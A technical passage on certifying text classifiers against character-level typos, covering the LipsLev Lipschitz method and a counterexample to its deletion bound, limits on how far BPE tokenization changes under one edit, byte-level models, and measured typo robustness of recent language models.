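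*CluCERT* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to large language models. It masks random words and replaces them with words of similar meaning, then takes a vote as before. The model therefore reads nearly ordinary text, which matters if it wasn't trained on fragments. But the guarantee covers changes to a few words. Unlike random deletion, the method isn't based on Levenshtein distance, so it doesn't give the same protection against an attacker who can insert or delete spaces.

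## Lipschitz bounds in Levenshtein distance

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher introduced LipsLev in 2025. It needs one run of the classifier for each certificate, compared with 5,000 for random deletion. LipsLev calculates in advance the most that a single character edit can change the classifier's scores on any text, then compares that number with the scores on the text being certified. The certificates are deterministic and count edits in characters. However, the theorem behind them is false for insertions and deletions, and correcting it makes the certified radii smaller.

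### From a margin to a radius

The margin of a text S is the correct label's score minus another label's score, written g(S). A number G is a Lipschitz constant for g in Levenshtein distance if, for any two texts,

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G · d(S, S′)

Each edit can then lower the margin by at most G. Suppose a text has a margin of 6 and G is 2.4. The margin is at least 3.6 after one edit and at least 1.2 after two, but three edits could lower it to −1.2 and change the label. The certified radius is therefore

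⌊ g(S) / G ⌋ = ⌊ 6 / 2.4 ⌋ = 2

(If the division comes out even, the last edit could produce a tie, so a strict certificate has to stop one edit earlier.)

With more than two labels, each competing label has its own margin and constant, and the certified radius is the smallest of the resulting radii. If Sports scores 6 below World with a constant of 2.4, and Business scores 4 below World with a constant of 1, the radii are 2 and 4. The certified radius is therefore 2, the radius for Sports, even though Business has a higher score than Sports.

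Researchers have certified image classifiers with Lipschitz bounds for about ten years. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that the approach needs a network whose Lipschitz constant is known and training that makes its margins large compared with that constant. For images, the distance is usually the length of the vector of pixel changes, but text needs a distance that allows for insertions and deletions.

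### A distance between sequences of vectors

Levenshtein distance compares strings, but a network's first step turns the string into a sequence of vectors. To measure how an edit changes these sequences at each layer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use "edit distance with real penalty" (ERP). Chen and Ng invented ERP in *On The Marriage of Lp-norms and Edit Distance* (2004) to compare time series such as share prices.

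ERP uses the same kind of table as Levenshtein distance, with different costs. Let x and y be the last vectors of the sequences X and Y, and let X⁻ and Y⁻ be the sequences without them. Then

ERP(X, Y) = min { ERP(X⁻, Y) + ‖x‖, ERP(X, Y⁻) + ‖y‖, ERP(X⁻, Y⁻) + ‖x − y‖ }

Deleting or inserting a vector adds its size to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the size of their difference. In one of Chen and Ng's examples, the sequences (1, 2) and (2, 3, 3) are at distance 5. Replacing 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 adds 1 each, and inserting the remaining 3 adds 3.

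The size ‖x‖ can be the sum of the absolute values of the entries (p = 1), the Euclidean length (p = 2) or the largest absolute value (p = ∞). If every character is a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, every edit counts as exactly 1 under p = ∞, so ERP equals Levenshtein distance.

Inserting a vector of zeros adds nothing to the distance, so the sequences 3, 5 and 3, 0, 5 are at distance 0. Chen and Ng wanted this for time series so that gaps don't change the area under the curve. For networks that process text, it causes the problem described below.

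### One constant per layer

The classifiers in the experiments turn each character into an embedding and slide a filter over the text. At each position, the filter multiplies each of q neighbouring embeddings by its own matrix, K₁ to K_q, and adds the results. After ReLU, the network sums the vectors from all positions, and a final layer turns the sum into scores. LipsLev assigns a Lipschitz constant to each of these steps.

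For the embeddings, the constant is the most that one edit can cost in ERP distance:

M(E) = the largest value of ‖e_a‖ or ‖e_a − e_b‖ over all characters a and b

For the filter, it is

M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖

where ‖K_i‖ is the most by which K_i can lengthen a vector. ReLU and the sum over positions have a constant of 1, because neither can increase the total difference. The final layer contributes the size of the difference between the weight vectors for the two labels, w_y and w_ŷ. (For p = 1 this size is measured with p = ∞, and the other way round.) The theorem, number 4.3 in the paper, states that the product is a Lipschitz constant for the margin:

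G = ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ · M(K) · M(E)

A network with several filter layers has one factor M(K) for each.

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers: 0.5 for a, −0.3 for b and 0.2 for c. The largest difference between them is 0.8, so M(E) = 0.8. A filter with weights 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 has M(K) = 1. If the final layer's weights for the two labels differ by 3, G is 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4, the constant used above.

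The theorem is correct for substitutions. Replacing a character leaves all the others in place, so it affects only the q windows that contain that character. The character appears once at each filter position across these windows, so the outputs change by at most (‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖) · ‖e_a − e_b‖ in total. The same argument works at every later layer, so the product of the constants is a valid Lipschitz bound for substitutions at any depth.

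### Training with the constants built in

For an ordinary trained network, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants usually gives a G so large that the certified radius is zero. Dividing each layer by its constant after training would not help, because the margin would shrink by the same factor as G.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by the current value of that layer's Lipschitz constant during training, so that the rescaled layer has a constant of 1 whatever its weights are. Training then has to find weights that separate the labels well for their size, because large weights alone no longer produce large margins. After training, the constants are fixed, and a certificate takes one run of the network plus a division.

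The restriction lowers accuracy. The SST-2 networks labelled about 70% of unaltered texts correctly, and the best AG-News networks about 75%. Huang and colleagues' small networks from 2019 did better on both datasets after interval training, but they had to resist only the replacement of characters with ones on neighbouring keys.

### Reported results

The table compares LipsLev with an exhaustive check and with the interval bounds that Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted to insertions and deletions. The AG-News results come from their conference slides:

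| Norm | Clean | Exhaustive check, one edit | Interval bounds, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | 65.23% | 47.87% | 27.77% | 32.33% | 11.60% |
| p = 1 | 69.63% | 54.43% | 18.93% | 34.50% | 12.53% |
| p = 2 | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |

On SST-2, LipsLev's verified accuracy was 18.69% for one edit and 1.83% for two. A classifier that always gave the same answer would have a verified accuracy of about 25% on AG-News and 50% on SST-2, because no edit could change its answer. Only the one-edit results on AG-News are better than that.

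The adapted interval bounds certified more texts than LipsLev on SST-2 and IMDB. Their advantage is that they are calculated for the particular text, whereas G has to cover the worst edit to any text. But there is little reason to use them here, since they took slightly longer than the exhaustive check, which gives the exact answer.

LipsLev took 0.0097 seconds per AG-News text with p = 2, about 3,000 times faster than the exhaustive check. With the other two norms it took about 0.0015 seconds and was more than 10,000 times faster, which is the "4 orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract. Part of this advantage comes from the exhaustive check running the network on the whole of every altered text. In a network with one filter layer, an edit affects only the windows around it, which is at most 10 of about 250 windows for a filter of width 10 and a text of 240 characters. A check that reran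 only those windows would be much faster.

Neither the exhaustive check nor the interval bounds gave any result for two edits. LipsLev's most distinctive results are therefore its two-edit figures, which depend entirely on the theorem.

### A deletion that breaks the bound

A network with a two-letter alphabet is enough to test the theorem. Let the embeddings of A and B be 1 and 0, and let the filter have width 10 and weights that alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. The score is the sum of the outputs after ReLU. Then M(E) = 1, M(K) = 10, and the final layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so by the theorem one edit can change the score by at most 10.

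In a long text ABABAB…, a window that starts with A has its five As in the positions with weight +1, so its output is 5. A window that starts with B has them in the positions with weight −1, which gives −5 before ReLU and 0 after it.

Now delete one B far from the ends of the text. Ten windows contained that B. Five of them started with A, so the deletion removes 5 × 5 = 25 from the score. It also creates nine new windows across the gap, where two As are now next to each other:

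| New window | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A·ABABABABA | −4 | 0 |
| BA·ABABABAB | 3 | 3 |
| ABA·ABABABA | −2 | 0 |
| BABA·ABABAB | 1 | 1 |
| ABABA·ABABA | 0 | 0 |
| BABABA·ABAB | −1 | 0 |
| ABABABA·ABA | 2 | 2 |
| BABABABA·AB | −3 | 0 |
| ABABABABA·A | 4 | 4 |

The new windows add 10, so the score falls by 15, which is more than the theorem allows.

This can produce a wrong certificate. Suppose the margin is this score minus a constant, chosen so that the original text has a margin of 12. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect how much an edit can change the margin, so LipsLev would certify a radius of ⌊12 / 10⌋ = 1. But deleting the B lowers the margin to −3 and changes the label.

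The example works with all three norms, because they give the same value for a single number. Shorter filters can also violate the bound. Let N be the vector (1, 0) and P the vector (0, 1), and take a filter of width 5 that adds 1 if the last letter in its window is P and subtracts 1 if the first is N. In the text NPNPNP…, the first and last letters of every window are the same, so windows that start with P give 1 and the others give −1, which becomes 0. Deleting a P from the middle removes three windows that give 1. The four new windows have different first and last letters, so they all give 0. The score falls by 3, but the theorem's bound is only 2 with p = ∞ and about 2.83 with p = 2.

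### The faulty step

The cause is that inserting zeros adds nothing to ERP distance. Since B is a zero vector, the texts with and without it are at ERP distance 0. The proof requires every filter layer to increase ERP distance by a factor of at most M(K), so the outputs would also have to be at distance 0. But removing the B moves everything after it one place to the left, and the filter then combines letters that were not in the same relative positions before.

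For example, the sequences (3, 0, 5) and (3, 5) are at ERP distance 0. A filter that pads the ends with zeros and adds each pair of neighbours turns them into (3, 3, 5, 5) and (3, 8, 5), which are at ERP distance 6.

The mistake is in the last step of Lemma S9, in the paper's appendix. A filter's output is the sum of q copies of its input, each shifted by a different number of places and multiplied by its own matrix. After a deletion, the gap is in a different place in each copy. The lemma adds up the distances as if each copy could have its own best alignment. But the copies have already been added together, so they must share one alignment, which can't put the gap in the right place for every copy.

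No correction seems to have appeared. As of January 2026, the paper's version history listed only two versions, dated 23 January and 20 February 2025. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) restate the theorem without comment in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, though they correct other published constants, including those of softmax and the sigmoid function.

### A larger constant

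For networks with one filter layer, a larger constant repairs the theorem. Deleting a letter removes q windows and creates q − 1. Each new window can be paired with an old one that agrees with it on one side of the gap, so that the two differ only on the other side. One old window is left over. If the deleted letter was in place u of that window, then place i of the filter holds different letters in |i − u| of the pairs. Counting the leftover window as well, the total change is at most M(E) times

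N(K) = min over u of Σ (1 + |i − u|) · ‖K_i‖

An insertion is a deletion in reverse, so the same limit applies. Replacing M(K) with N(K) in the formula for G gives a constant that is valid for all three kinds of edit. It takes almost no extra computation. How much larger it is depends on where the filter's weight lies:

| Filter's weight | N(K) / M(K), width 5 | N(K) / M(K), width 10 |
|---|---|---|
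| All in one place | 1 | 1 |
| Spread evenly | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Half at each end | 3 | 5.5 |

The last row is the worst case, (q + 1) / 2. In the earlier example with weights 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, the best choice is u = 1, which gives N(K) = 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.5. G rises from 2.4 to 3.6, so the radius of the text with a margin of 6 falls from 2 to 1.

This constant may be larger than necessary. For the alternating filter of width 10, N(K) is 35, while the deletion above changes the score by 15. The smallest valid constant for that network is between 15 and 35.

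A certificate can also keep the smaller constant for substitutions and use the larger one only for insertions and deletions. The label is then safe from s substitutions and t insertions or deletions if the margin is greater than s times the smaller constant plus t times the larger one. If the constants are 1 and 3.5, a margin of 4.2 covers four substitutions or one deletion, but not a deletion plus a substitution.

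The same pairing works in deeper networks. If each layer is divided by its M(K), the first layer multiplies the constant by at most (q + 1) / 2, and each later layer adds at most (q − 1) / 2 to that factor. A network with two layers of width q = 10 would need a constant up to 10 times the stated one.

### What remains of the reported certificates

LipsLev's reported figures hold against substitutions alone. It proves that 38.80% of AG-News texts are safe from any single substitution and 13.93% from any two. It also covers a swap of two neighbouring characters, if the swap counts as two substitutions.

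The paper's proof does not support the figures for insertions and deletions, but the certificates may still all be correct. The counterexamples use networks built to break the bound and texts that alternate between two letters. A trained network may never lose more than G from one deletion in English text. Enough wrong certificates would have pushed LipsLev's certified accuracy above the exact robust accuracy, but this never happened in the reported one-edit experiments.

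This is weak evidence, since the gap between 38.80% and 62.07% is wide enough to hide individual errors. A stronger test would look for texts that LipsLev certified for one edit but the exhaustive check found to be vulnerable. For a thousand AG-News texts, about 388 would need checking, which would take around three hours at the reported speed. C4DT's *LipsLev*, a software listing from a research centre at the Swiss university EPFL, describes public code with verification methods and pre-trained models, so other researchers could run this test.

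For the networks as trained, the larger constant would probably remove most of the certificates against arbitrary edits. If a filter of width 10 spreads its weight evenly, a text needs a margin of 3.5 times the old G to be certified for one edit. Only 13.93% of AG-News texts have a margin of at least twice the old G, so certified accuracy for one edit would be below 13.93%. On SST-2, with a filter of width 5, the factor would be 2.2 and certified accuracy for one edit would be below 1.83%.

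Training with the larger constant from the start could recover some of the loss, because it would favour a filter with its weight concentrated in a few adjacent positions. If the weight is split equally between three adjacent positions, for example, N(K) is only 1.67 times M(K). But such a filter covers only three characters at a time, so accuracy on unaltered text might fall further.

### Larger networks

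Abad Rocamora and colleagues list tokenizers, self-attention and larger models as open problems. Self-attention is difficult because it multiplies parts of the input by each other. Suppose one position has the value x and two others have the values t and −t. Each position outputs an average of all three values, with each value weighted by the exponential of its product with the position's own value. When x = 0, the first position gives t and −t equal weight, so its output is 0. Raising x by a tiny amount δ changes that output by about 67δ if t is 10 and by about 6,667δ if t is 100, and no single Lipschitz constant holds for every t.

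Some versions of attention have a Lipschitz constant, including one that replaces dot products with squared distances, but Luo and colleagues report that this version's bound still grows with the length of the text. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

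Any text classifier whose scores have a limited range has a Lipschitz constant in Levenshtein distance, because two different texts are always at least one edit apart. The main difficulty is that for a classifier like BERT, this constant can be too large to certify anything. In the "E2lections" example, one inserted digit moved nearly all the probability from World to Sci/Tech, so the margin between them fell by about 1.97. A margin between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so a constant that covers this edit gives every text a radius of zero, even texts that no single edit would affect. A useful certificate for such a model would need either a separate bound for each text or training that prevents jumps this large.

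## Subword tokenizers and character edits

BERT and nearly every language model since take subword tokens as input, and one typo can change several tokens. A robustness proof that counts edits in tokens therefore applies to typos only with a bound on how many tokens one character edit can change.

### A word and its typos under three merge rules

To tokenize a text, BPE starts with single characters and the ranked list of merge rules from its training. At each step it applies the highest-ranked rule that fits anywhere in the text, at the leftmost place where it fits, and it stops when no rule fits. Suppose the list has three rules:

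1. t + h → th
2. th + e → the
3. the + m → them

The word "them" becomes `th e m` after the first rule, then `the m`, and finally the single token `them`. The last column of the table gives the Levenshtein distance from that final tokenization, counted in tokens.

| Text | Edit | Tokens | Token edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| them | none | them | 0 |
| then | m replaced | the, n | 2 |
| tem | h deleted | t, e, m | 3 |
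| tjem | h replaced | t, j, e, m | 4 |
| txhem | x inserted | t, x, h, e, m | 5 |

In "tjem", the first rule doesn't apply because no t is followed by an h. The second rule then has no "th" to merge and the third has no "the", so one wrong letter stops every rule in the list from applying.

### From token edits to character edits

Suppose a certificate proves that a label cannot change within R token edits, and that one character edit, in any text, changes the token sequence by at most C token edits. An attacker who makes k character edits produces k texts in turn, each at most C token edits from the one before. The last is then at most kC token edits from the original, so the certificate covers

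⌊ R / C ⌋ character edits.

C must hold for every text, not only the original, because the second edit applies to a text that the first has already changed.

*CERT-ED* uses this rule with C = 2 to convert a radius in words to one in characters. Deleting subword tokens instead of words would cover fewer character edits for the same radius. A radius of six words covers three character edits, but a radius of six tokens covers only one if C is 5, and none if C is 7.

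### Moved boundaries and changed tokens

How large C can get for BPE was an open question until November 2026, when *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026) gave limits for it. The answer depends on whether one measures the change in the boundaries between tokens or the change in the sequence of tokens, because an edit's effects on the two can differ enormously in size.

Suppose a BPE merge list has the single rule a + a → aa. The text "aaaa" becomes aa, aa. With one more a in front, "aaaaa" becomes aa, aa, a. BPE pairs letters from the left, so the new letter pairs with the old first letter, the old second letter pairs with the third, and the old fourth letter is left on its own. Each of the four original letters is now in a token that covers a different stretch of the text, and the same would happen to every letter in a row of a million a's. But the two token sequences differ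 only by a single a at the end, so their distance is 1.

Software that updates a tokenization after each keystroke has to handle token boundaries that move, but a certificate in token edits depends only on the edit distance between the two token sequences. A single character edit can make that distance greater than 1, even if the tokenizer's only merge rule joins a and a into aa. For example, inserting a b in the middle of "aa" replaces the single token aa with the tokens a, b, a, which are three token edits away.

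### How the worst case grows

Nidhögg's main limits on this distance require every rule that produces a token to come earlier in the list than every rule that uses it. The list for "them" meets this condition, and so do all 50,000 rules of GPT-2's tokenizer.

Without the condition, C can be infinite. Nidhögg lists six rules in this order: a + a, a + b, a + ab, b + aab, aab + b, aa + b. The last rule produces aab, which two earlier rules use. On "aabbaabb", the last rule builds an aab and the fifth joins it to the b that follows, giving aabb, aabb. With an extra b in front, the fourth rule takes priority over the fifth and joins the aab to the b before it. The next b then joins the second aab in the same way, giving baab, baab, b. The two sequences share no tokens, and a longer text of the same form would differ throughout.

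Under the ordering condition, BPE amounts to one pass through the text for each rule, in order, so one can follow an edit from pass to pass. At any stage, the token lists for the original and altered texts consist of stretches that agree and stretches that differ. Let c be the number of differing stretches and w their total length in tokens, counting the longer of the two versions of each stretch. The distance between the lists is at most w, because one can turn one list into the other by rewriting only the differing stretches.

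Before the first pass, the only difference is the edited character, so c = 1 and w = 1. Nidhögg proves that each pass raises w by at most c + 1. A rule that joins two copies of the same token, such as l + l, can also raise c by one, since an edit at the front of a row of l's can leave an unpaired l at its far end. Other rules cannot raise c. In the worst case, then, w grows by 2 in the first pass, 3 in the second and m + 1 in the last of m passes, which gives

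C ≤ 1 + 2 + 3 + … + (m + 1) = (m + 1)(m + 2) / 2

For the three rules above, the limit is 10. The exact worst case over all lists of three rules on a two-letter alphabet is 7. For lists of one, two, four and five rules, it is 3, 5, 9 and 11. These results exclude lists with a rule that needs a token no earlier rule produces. The search through the 308,816 lists of five rules took hours and up to 42 GB of memory.

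For GPT-2's 50,000 rules, the formula gives 50,001 × 50,002 / 2 = 1,250,075,001, so a certificate would have to cover 1.25 billion token edits to guarantee robustness to one character edit. Counting characters gives a smaller bound for any real document, because a text of n single-byte characters has at most n tokens.

Only 244 of GPT-2's rules join two copies of the same token, so c can rise at most 244 times. This lowers the limit to about 12.3 million, which is still useless. A better formula in m alone would not help either, because Nidhögg constructs lists of m rules for which a single insertion changes at least (m² + 11m + 20) / 10 tokens, rounded down, or about 250 million for 50,000 rules. GPT-2's own constant may be far smaller, but finding it would require analyzing its particular rules.

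With GPT-2's merge table, there is no limit to how far an edit can shift token boundaries. The 42nd rule joins two l's, so adding an l before a long row of them moves every boundary in the row. In the tables for OpenAI's newer models and Meta's Llama 3, the first rule joins two spaces, so an extra space has the same effect on a long run of spaces. These shifts run only to the right of the edit. GPT-2's tokens stay the same if they are at least 129 bytes to the left of it.

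### Splitting the text into words first

All these figures are for a merge table applied to the whole text at once. Real tokenizers usually split the text first and run BPE on each piece separately. GPT-2's tokenizer splits text into runs of letters, runs of digits, runs of other symbols, whitespace, and endings such as "'s". A run of letters, digits or symbols may include one space in front. No merge crosses the edge of a piece, so a typo in the middle of one word leaves the tokens of every other word unchanged.

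A piece of n one-byte characters has at most n tokens, and at most n + 1 after one such insertion, so the distance is at most n + 1. For a ten-letter word with its leading space, the limit is 12. Deleting the space between two such words affects all 22 of their characters, so the limit is 22.

Even with C reduced from 1.25 billion to 22, a certificate for six token edits covers no typos. The limit of 22 also requires short pieces, but Nidhögg points out that pieces can be arbitrarily long. For example, GPT-2's splitter treats Chinese characters as letters, so a whole clause without punctuation can form one piece.

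A program can do better by computing the limit for the specific text being certified. For one edit, it would tokenize every altered version of each word, as well as versions where neighbouring words join or a word splits, and record the largest token distance. An eight-letter word has about 840 versions within one edit over an alphabet of 50, and tokenizing them doesn't involve the neural network. For several edits, the program would do the same for words with two or more typos, then look for the combination that changes the most tokens in total.

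Average typos do much less damage than the worst ones. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports token distances after 10% random noise, divided by the length of the clean token sequence. For GPT-2's tokenizer, the result was 0.71 for character noise and 0.11 for whole-word noise. The other four tokenizers gave 0.66 to 0.86 for characters and 0.09 to 0.11 for words. If a GPT-2 token averages four characters, 100 tokens contain 400 characters, and altering 40 of them produces a distance of 71, or about 1.8 token edits per character edit. This estimate cannot serve as C, since an attacker would choose the most damaging edits.

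### Keeping the tokenizer out of the proof

Methods that act on the text before tokenization, such as Unicode normalization, RobEn and the word deletion in *CERT-ED*, avoid C.

Random deletion avoids the division by C only if it happens before tokenization. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reuses the *CERT-ED* certificate and describes the deleted units as tokens. In any system where those tokens are subwords rather than words, the radius is measured in token edits and must be divided by C to give a guarantee against typos.

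The model can instead read characters or bytes. If every character is one token, as in the small networks that Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified, C is 1. For a model that reads UTF-8 bytes, C is 1 for typos in plain English letters, but 4 if the attacker may use all of Unicode, because one edit can insert a four-byte emoji.

Many recent byte-level models have the same problem inside the network. Text is several times longer in bytes than in tokens, so these models combine neighbouring bytes to save computation. The Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into patches whose length depends on how predictable the text is, and a typo can move the patch boundaries. In *Going Deeper With Memories*, Khadangi (2026) proposes a model that combines neighbours in fixed pairs, seven times over. Adding x to the start of "abcdef" changes the pairs from ab, cd, ef to xa, bc, de, with f left over. Every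 pair changes in this example, though not in a row of identical letters. A layer-by-layer proof would have to cover changes along the whole text, but a black-box certificate would be unaffected.

### What tokenizers change under noise

A byte-level model avoids the problem of C, but it may not make fewer mistakes on misspelled text. Comparing existing models can't settle this, because they also differ in size and training data. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models with the same architecture, datasets and number of training steps, but each with a different existing tokenizer. Each model has about a billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

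The main test has 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, in all five languages. Native speakers wrote altered versions with errors people really make. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each model lost, so a model that falls from 80% to 68% has lost 15%. The names refer to the tokenizers, not to the well-known models that use them. "Noise" includes typos, missing spaces, scanning errors and look-alike characters. The last column averages over all the test's categories, including several not shown.

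| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar, English | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Unicode styling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% | 18% | 53% | 22% |
| XGLM | 10% | 12% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 16% | 19% | 55% | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 7% | 14% | 21% | 53% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 59% | 26% |
| Aya | 14% | 19% | 25% | 58% | 26% |
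| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 53% | 24% |

Altıntaş and colleagues describe TokenMonster and ByT5 as substantially more robust than standard subword tokenizers, though their results support this better for TokenMonster. ByT5's byte-level tokenization helped with English spelling and grammar and with noise in other languages, but on English noise the byte-level model's performance dropped exactly as much as that of the model with GPT-2's tokenizer.

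TokenMonster has only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English text. Its algorithm looks ahead before choosing a split and limits how many ways the same word can appear. For instance, it has one token for "hello", while many tokenizers have separate tokens for the word with and without a space in front. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains TokenMonster's robustness, but they can't be sure, because the 14 tokenizers differ in many ways. The model using TokenMonster was also less accurate on unaltered questions.

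XGLM's result on Unicode styling has a clearer cause. Its tokenizer applies NFKC normalization before splitting the text, so most styled letters reach the model as plain ones.

Outside English, deleting a single space can greatly change how text is tokenized. Without its space, the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("number of days") becomes gü, ns, ay, ısı in Llama-3.2's tokenizer, so the token ns contains letters from both words. Models with up to seven billion parameters had similar problems. With Llama-3.2's tokenizer, the average performance loss was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters and 22% at seven billion, and most of the improvement was on noisy text.

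Byte-level input may be more useful when a model can train on the kind of noise it will face. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) compares a three-billion-parameter Llama model with byte-level models derived from it, all trained on noisy versions of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best of four endings to a short passage. On text with its characters spaced apart, the subword model's accuracy stayed at 46.59% after ten passes through the training data, while one byte-level model's accuracy rose from 48.78% to 56.07%. This is close to the worst case for a subword tokenizer because spacing out the letters prevents nearly all merges. The byte-level advantage on ordinary typos is probably smaller.

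Khadangi also tested five byte-level models on noisy HellaSwag questions, but included no subword model for comparison. The byte-level models lost about a point or less when characters were missing, but they had little accuracy to lose, since they scored only 29% to 30% on clean text and guessing would give 25%.

*One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a subword model with 27 billion parameters to work on bytes. Its average score on 15 tasks that involve Chinese characters, such as inserting or deleting one, rose from 54.4% to 64.0%. When both versions could reason before answering, the gap nearly disappeared, at 87.8% against 89.1%. The converted model also lost some of its knowledge about Chinese characters and took two to four times as many steps to write its answers. These tasks test whether a model can work with spelling, not whether it can answer correctly despite a typo.

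### When only the split changes

A typo changes a word's letters and usually also how the tokenizer splits the rest of the word. Researchers can study the effect of the split separately by keeping the text the same and giving the model an unusual split, such as "prob" and "able" for "probable".

Models trained only to predict text perform badly on extreme splits. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that two such models, OLMo2 and Llama-3.1, produced barely readable text with words like "Yoou" and "haviin" when given prompts split into single characters. The ability to handle such prompts appeared in the next stage of training, in which models learn from examples of instructions and good responses.

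In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) found signs of tolerance earlier in training. They gave programming problems to versions of OLMo-2, an open seven-billion-parameter model, from successive points in training, and compared the model's internal state after the usual split with its state after random alternatives. During training, the states moved closer together in the layers they examined, except the last, where the average difference grew. Typos produced the same pattern. The model got better at writing correct programs from unusual splits slowly in early training and then sharply when trained on instruction examples, in step with its improvement on the usual splits.

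The tolerance was incomplete. Jain and colleagues ran the model on several splits of each problem, always choosing the most probable next token, so that only the split could affect the answer. Some splits led to correct programs that the model never produced when sampled repeatedly on the usual split, and others led to wrong answers on easy problems. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that tolerance also varies between languages.

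This suggests that many of the token changes a typo causes have little effect on a well-trained model, so a certificate that treats every token edit as equally harmful may be far too cautious. It doesn't reduce C, which depends only on the tokenizer. We also can't assume this tolerance in a proof, because splitting the same text differently sometimes changes the model's answer.

### Three obstacles to Lipschitz certificates for transformers

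Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending LipsLev to transformers.

A Lipschitz certificate for character edits requires a limit on C, the largest number of token edits that one character edit can cause in the tokenizer's output. If the model's scores change by at most G for each token edit, they change by at most G × C for each character edit. Nidhögg gives limits on C for BPE, but they are far too large to use unless the text is first split into words, and they don't cover tokenizers that use other algorithms.

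Doing without a tokenizer leads to the second obstacle, which is that transformers perform poorly on character-level tasks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite results from 2021 on classifying film reviews one character at a time. This obstacle is now less serious. The byte-level model in *TokSuite* answered most of the unaltered questions correctly, and the approach also works at a much larger scale, as the converted model with 27 billion parameters shows.

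The third obstacle is that ordinary self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. For images, researchers have either changed the transformer so that it has one or calculated a local constant that holds near a particular input. Both approaches measure numerical changes to an input of fixed size, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues think they would be hard to extend to insertions and deletions. Switching to bytes does not remove this obstacle and may make it worse, because the bound for squared-distance attention grows with input length. In the *TokSuite* training data, a text was nearly five times as long in bytes as in tokens from Google's Gemma-2.

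## Whether typos still matter for large language models

The largest models certified against typos so far are about the size of BERT. Today's large language models are far bigger and read misspelled text much better, so people may no longer need such certificates.

One position is that typo certificates address a 2019 problem that is now outdated. Language models have since trained on huge amounts of internet text, including typos, and they use the whole context to work out what a misspelled word means. Someone who wants to mislead a large model can also reword a request or add false information, which no typo certificate covers. On this view, a proof against misspellings would block one of the attacker's weaker options while making the model less accurate for everyone.

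The opposing position is that a model can tolerate nearly all typos and still be easy to attack. Suppose one in a thousand single-character edits changes a model's answer. In a test with one random typo per question, about 0.1% of answers would change. But a 240-character text has about 23,800 versions within one edit, so about 24 of them would change the answer, and an attacker needs only one. Averages also hide larger losses in some languages and tasks. And small classifiers, which are more sensitive to typos, still do much of the spam filtering and misuse detection.

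### Tests on commercial models

Two studies from 2026 tested commercial models that are no longer the companies' newest. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in 10% of the words, either replacing it with the character on a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next character. The table shows average accuracy on four tests: yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), practical common sense (PIQA), choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

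| Model | Unaltered | Neighbouring keys | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

The GPT models answered only 100 questions per test, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, GPT-5.4 clearly lost accuracy, and it lost more when it reasoned before answering. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an early misreading carries through the longer chain of reasoning.

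Part of the loss in mathematics occurs because the alterations could hit digits. A model that receives 84 instead of 48 has a different problem to solve, so a wrong answer need not be a reading failure. Of the problems they had previously solved, four open models got 77% wrong when swaps hit a number, compared with 33% when swaps hit only other words.

The losses on the other tests are harder to explain. With neighbouring-key typos in 30% of words, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on PIQA fell from 89.2% to 49.4%. PIQA offers two options per question, so this is no better than guessing. Other studies report much smaller losses at higher typo rates. The loss may be larger here because some typos also affected the instructions or the answer labels.

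*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) kept typos out of equations and checked that the altered questions still had the same answers. An AI judge, which agreed with human experts 94% of the time, found that only five of 2,400 questions failed this check. Each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, yet the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by only about 2%. This is good evidence for the first position.

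Some other small changes did more harm. On six multiple-choice tests, Romanou and colleagues took the worst result among a group of changes that included typos, missing common words, extra spaces, and joined or split words. The average drop was 6.5 points for Claude, 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 7.1 to 9.4 for three Llama models. Joining or splitting words only deletes or inserts a space, so a certificate for character edits would have to cover both.

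Reasoning helped Claude slightly, unlike GPT-5.4. It reduced the average loss from typos, missing common words and extra spaces from 2.79 points to 2.38.

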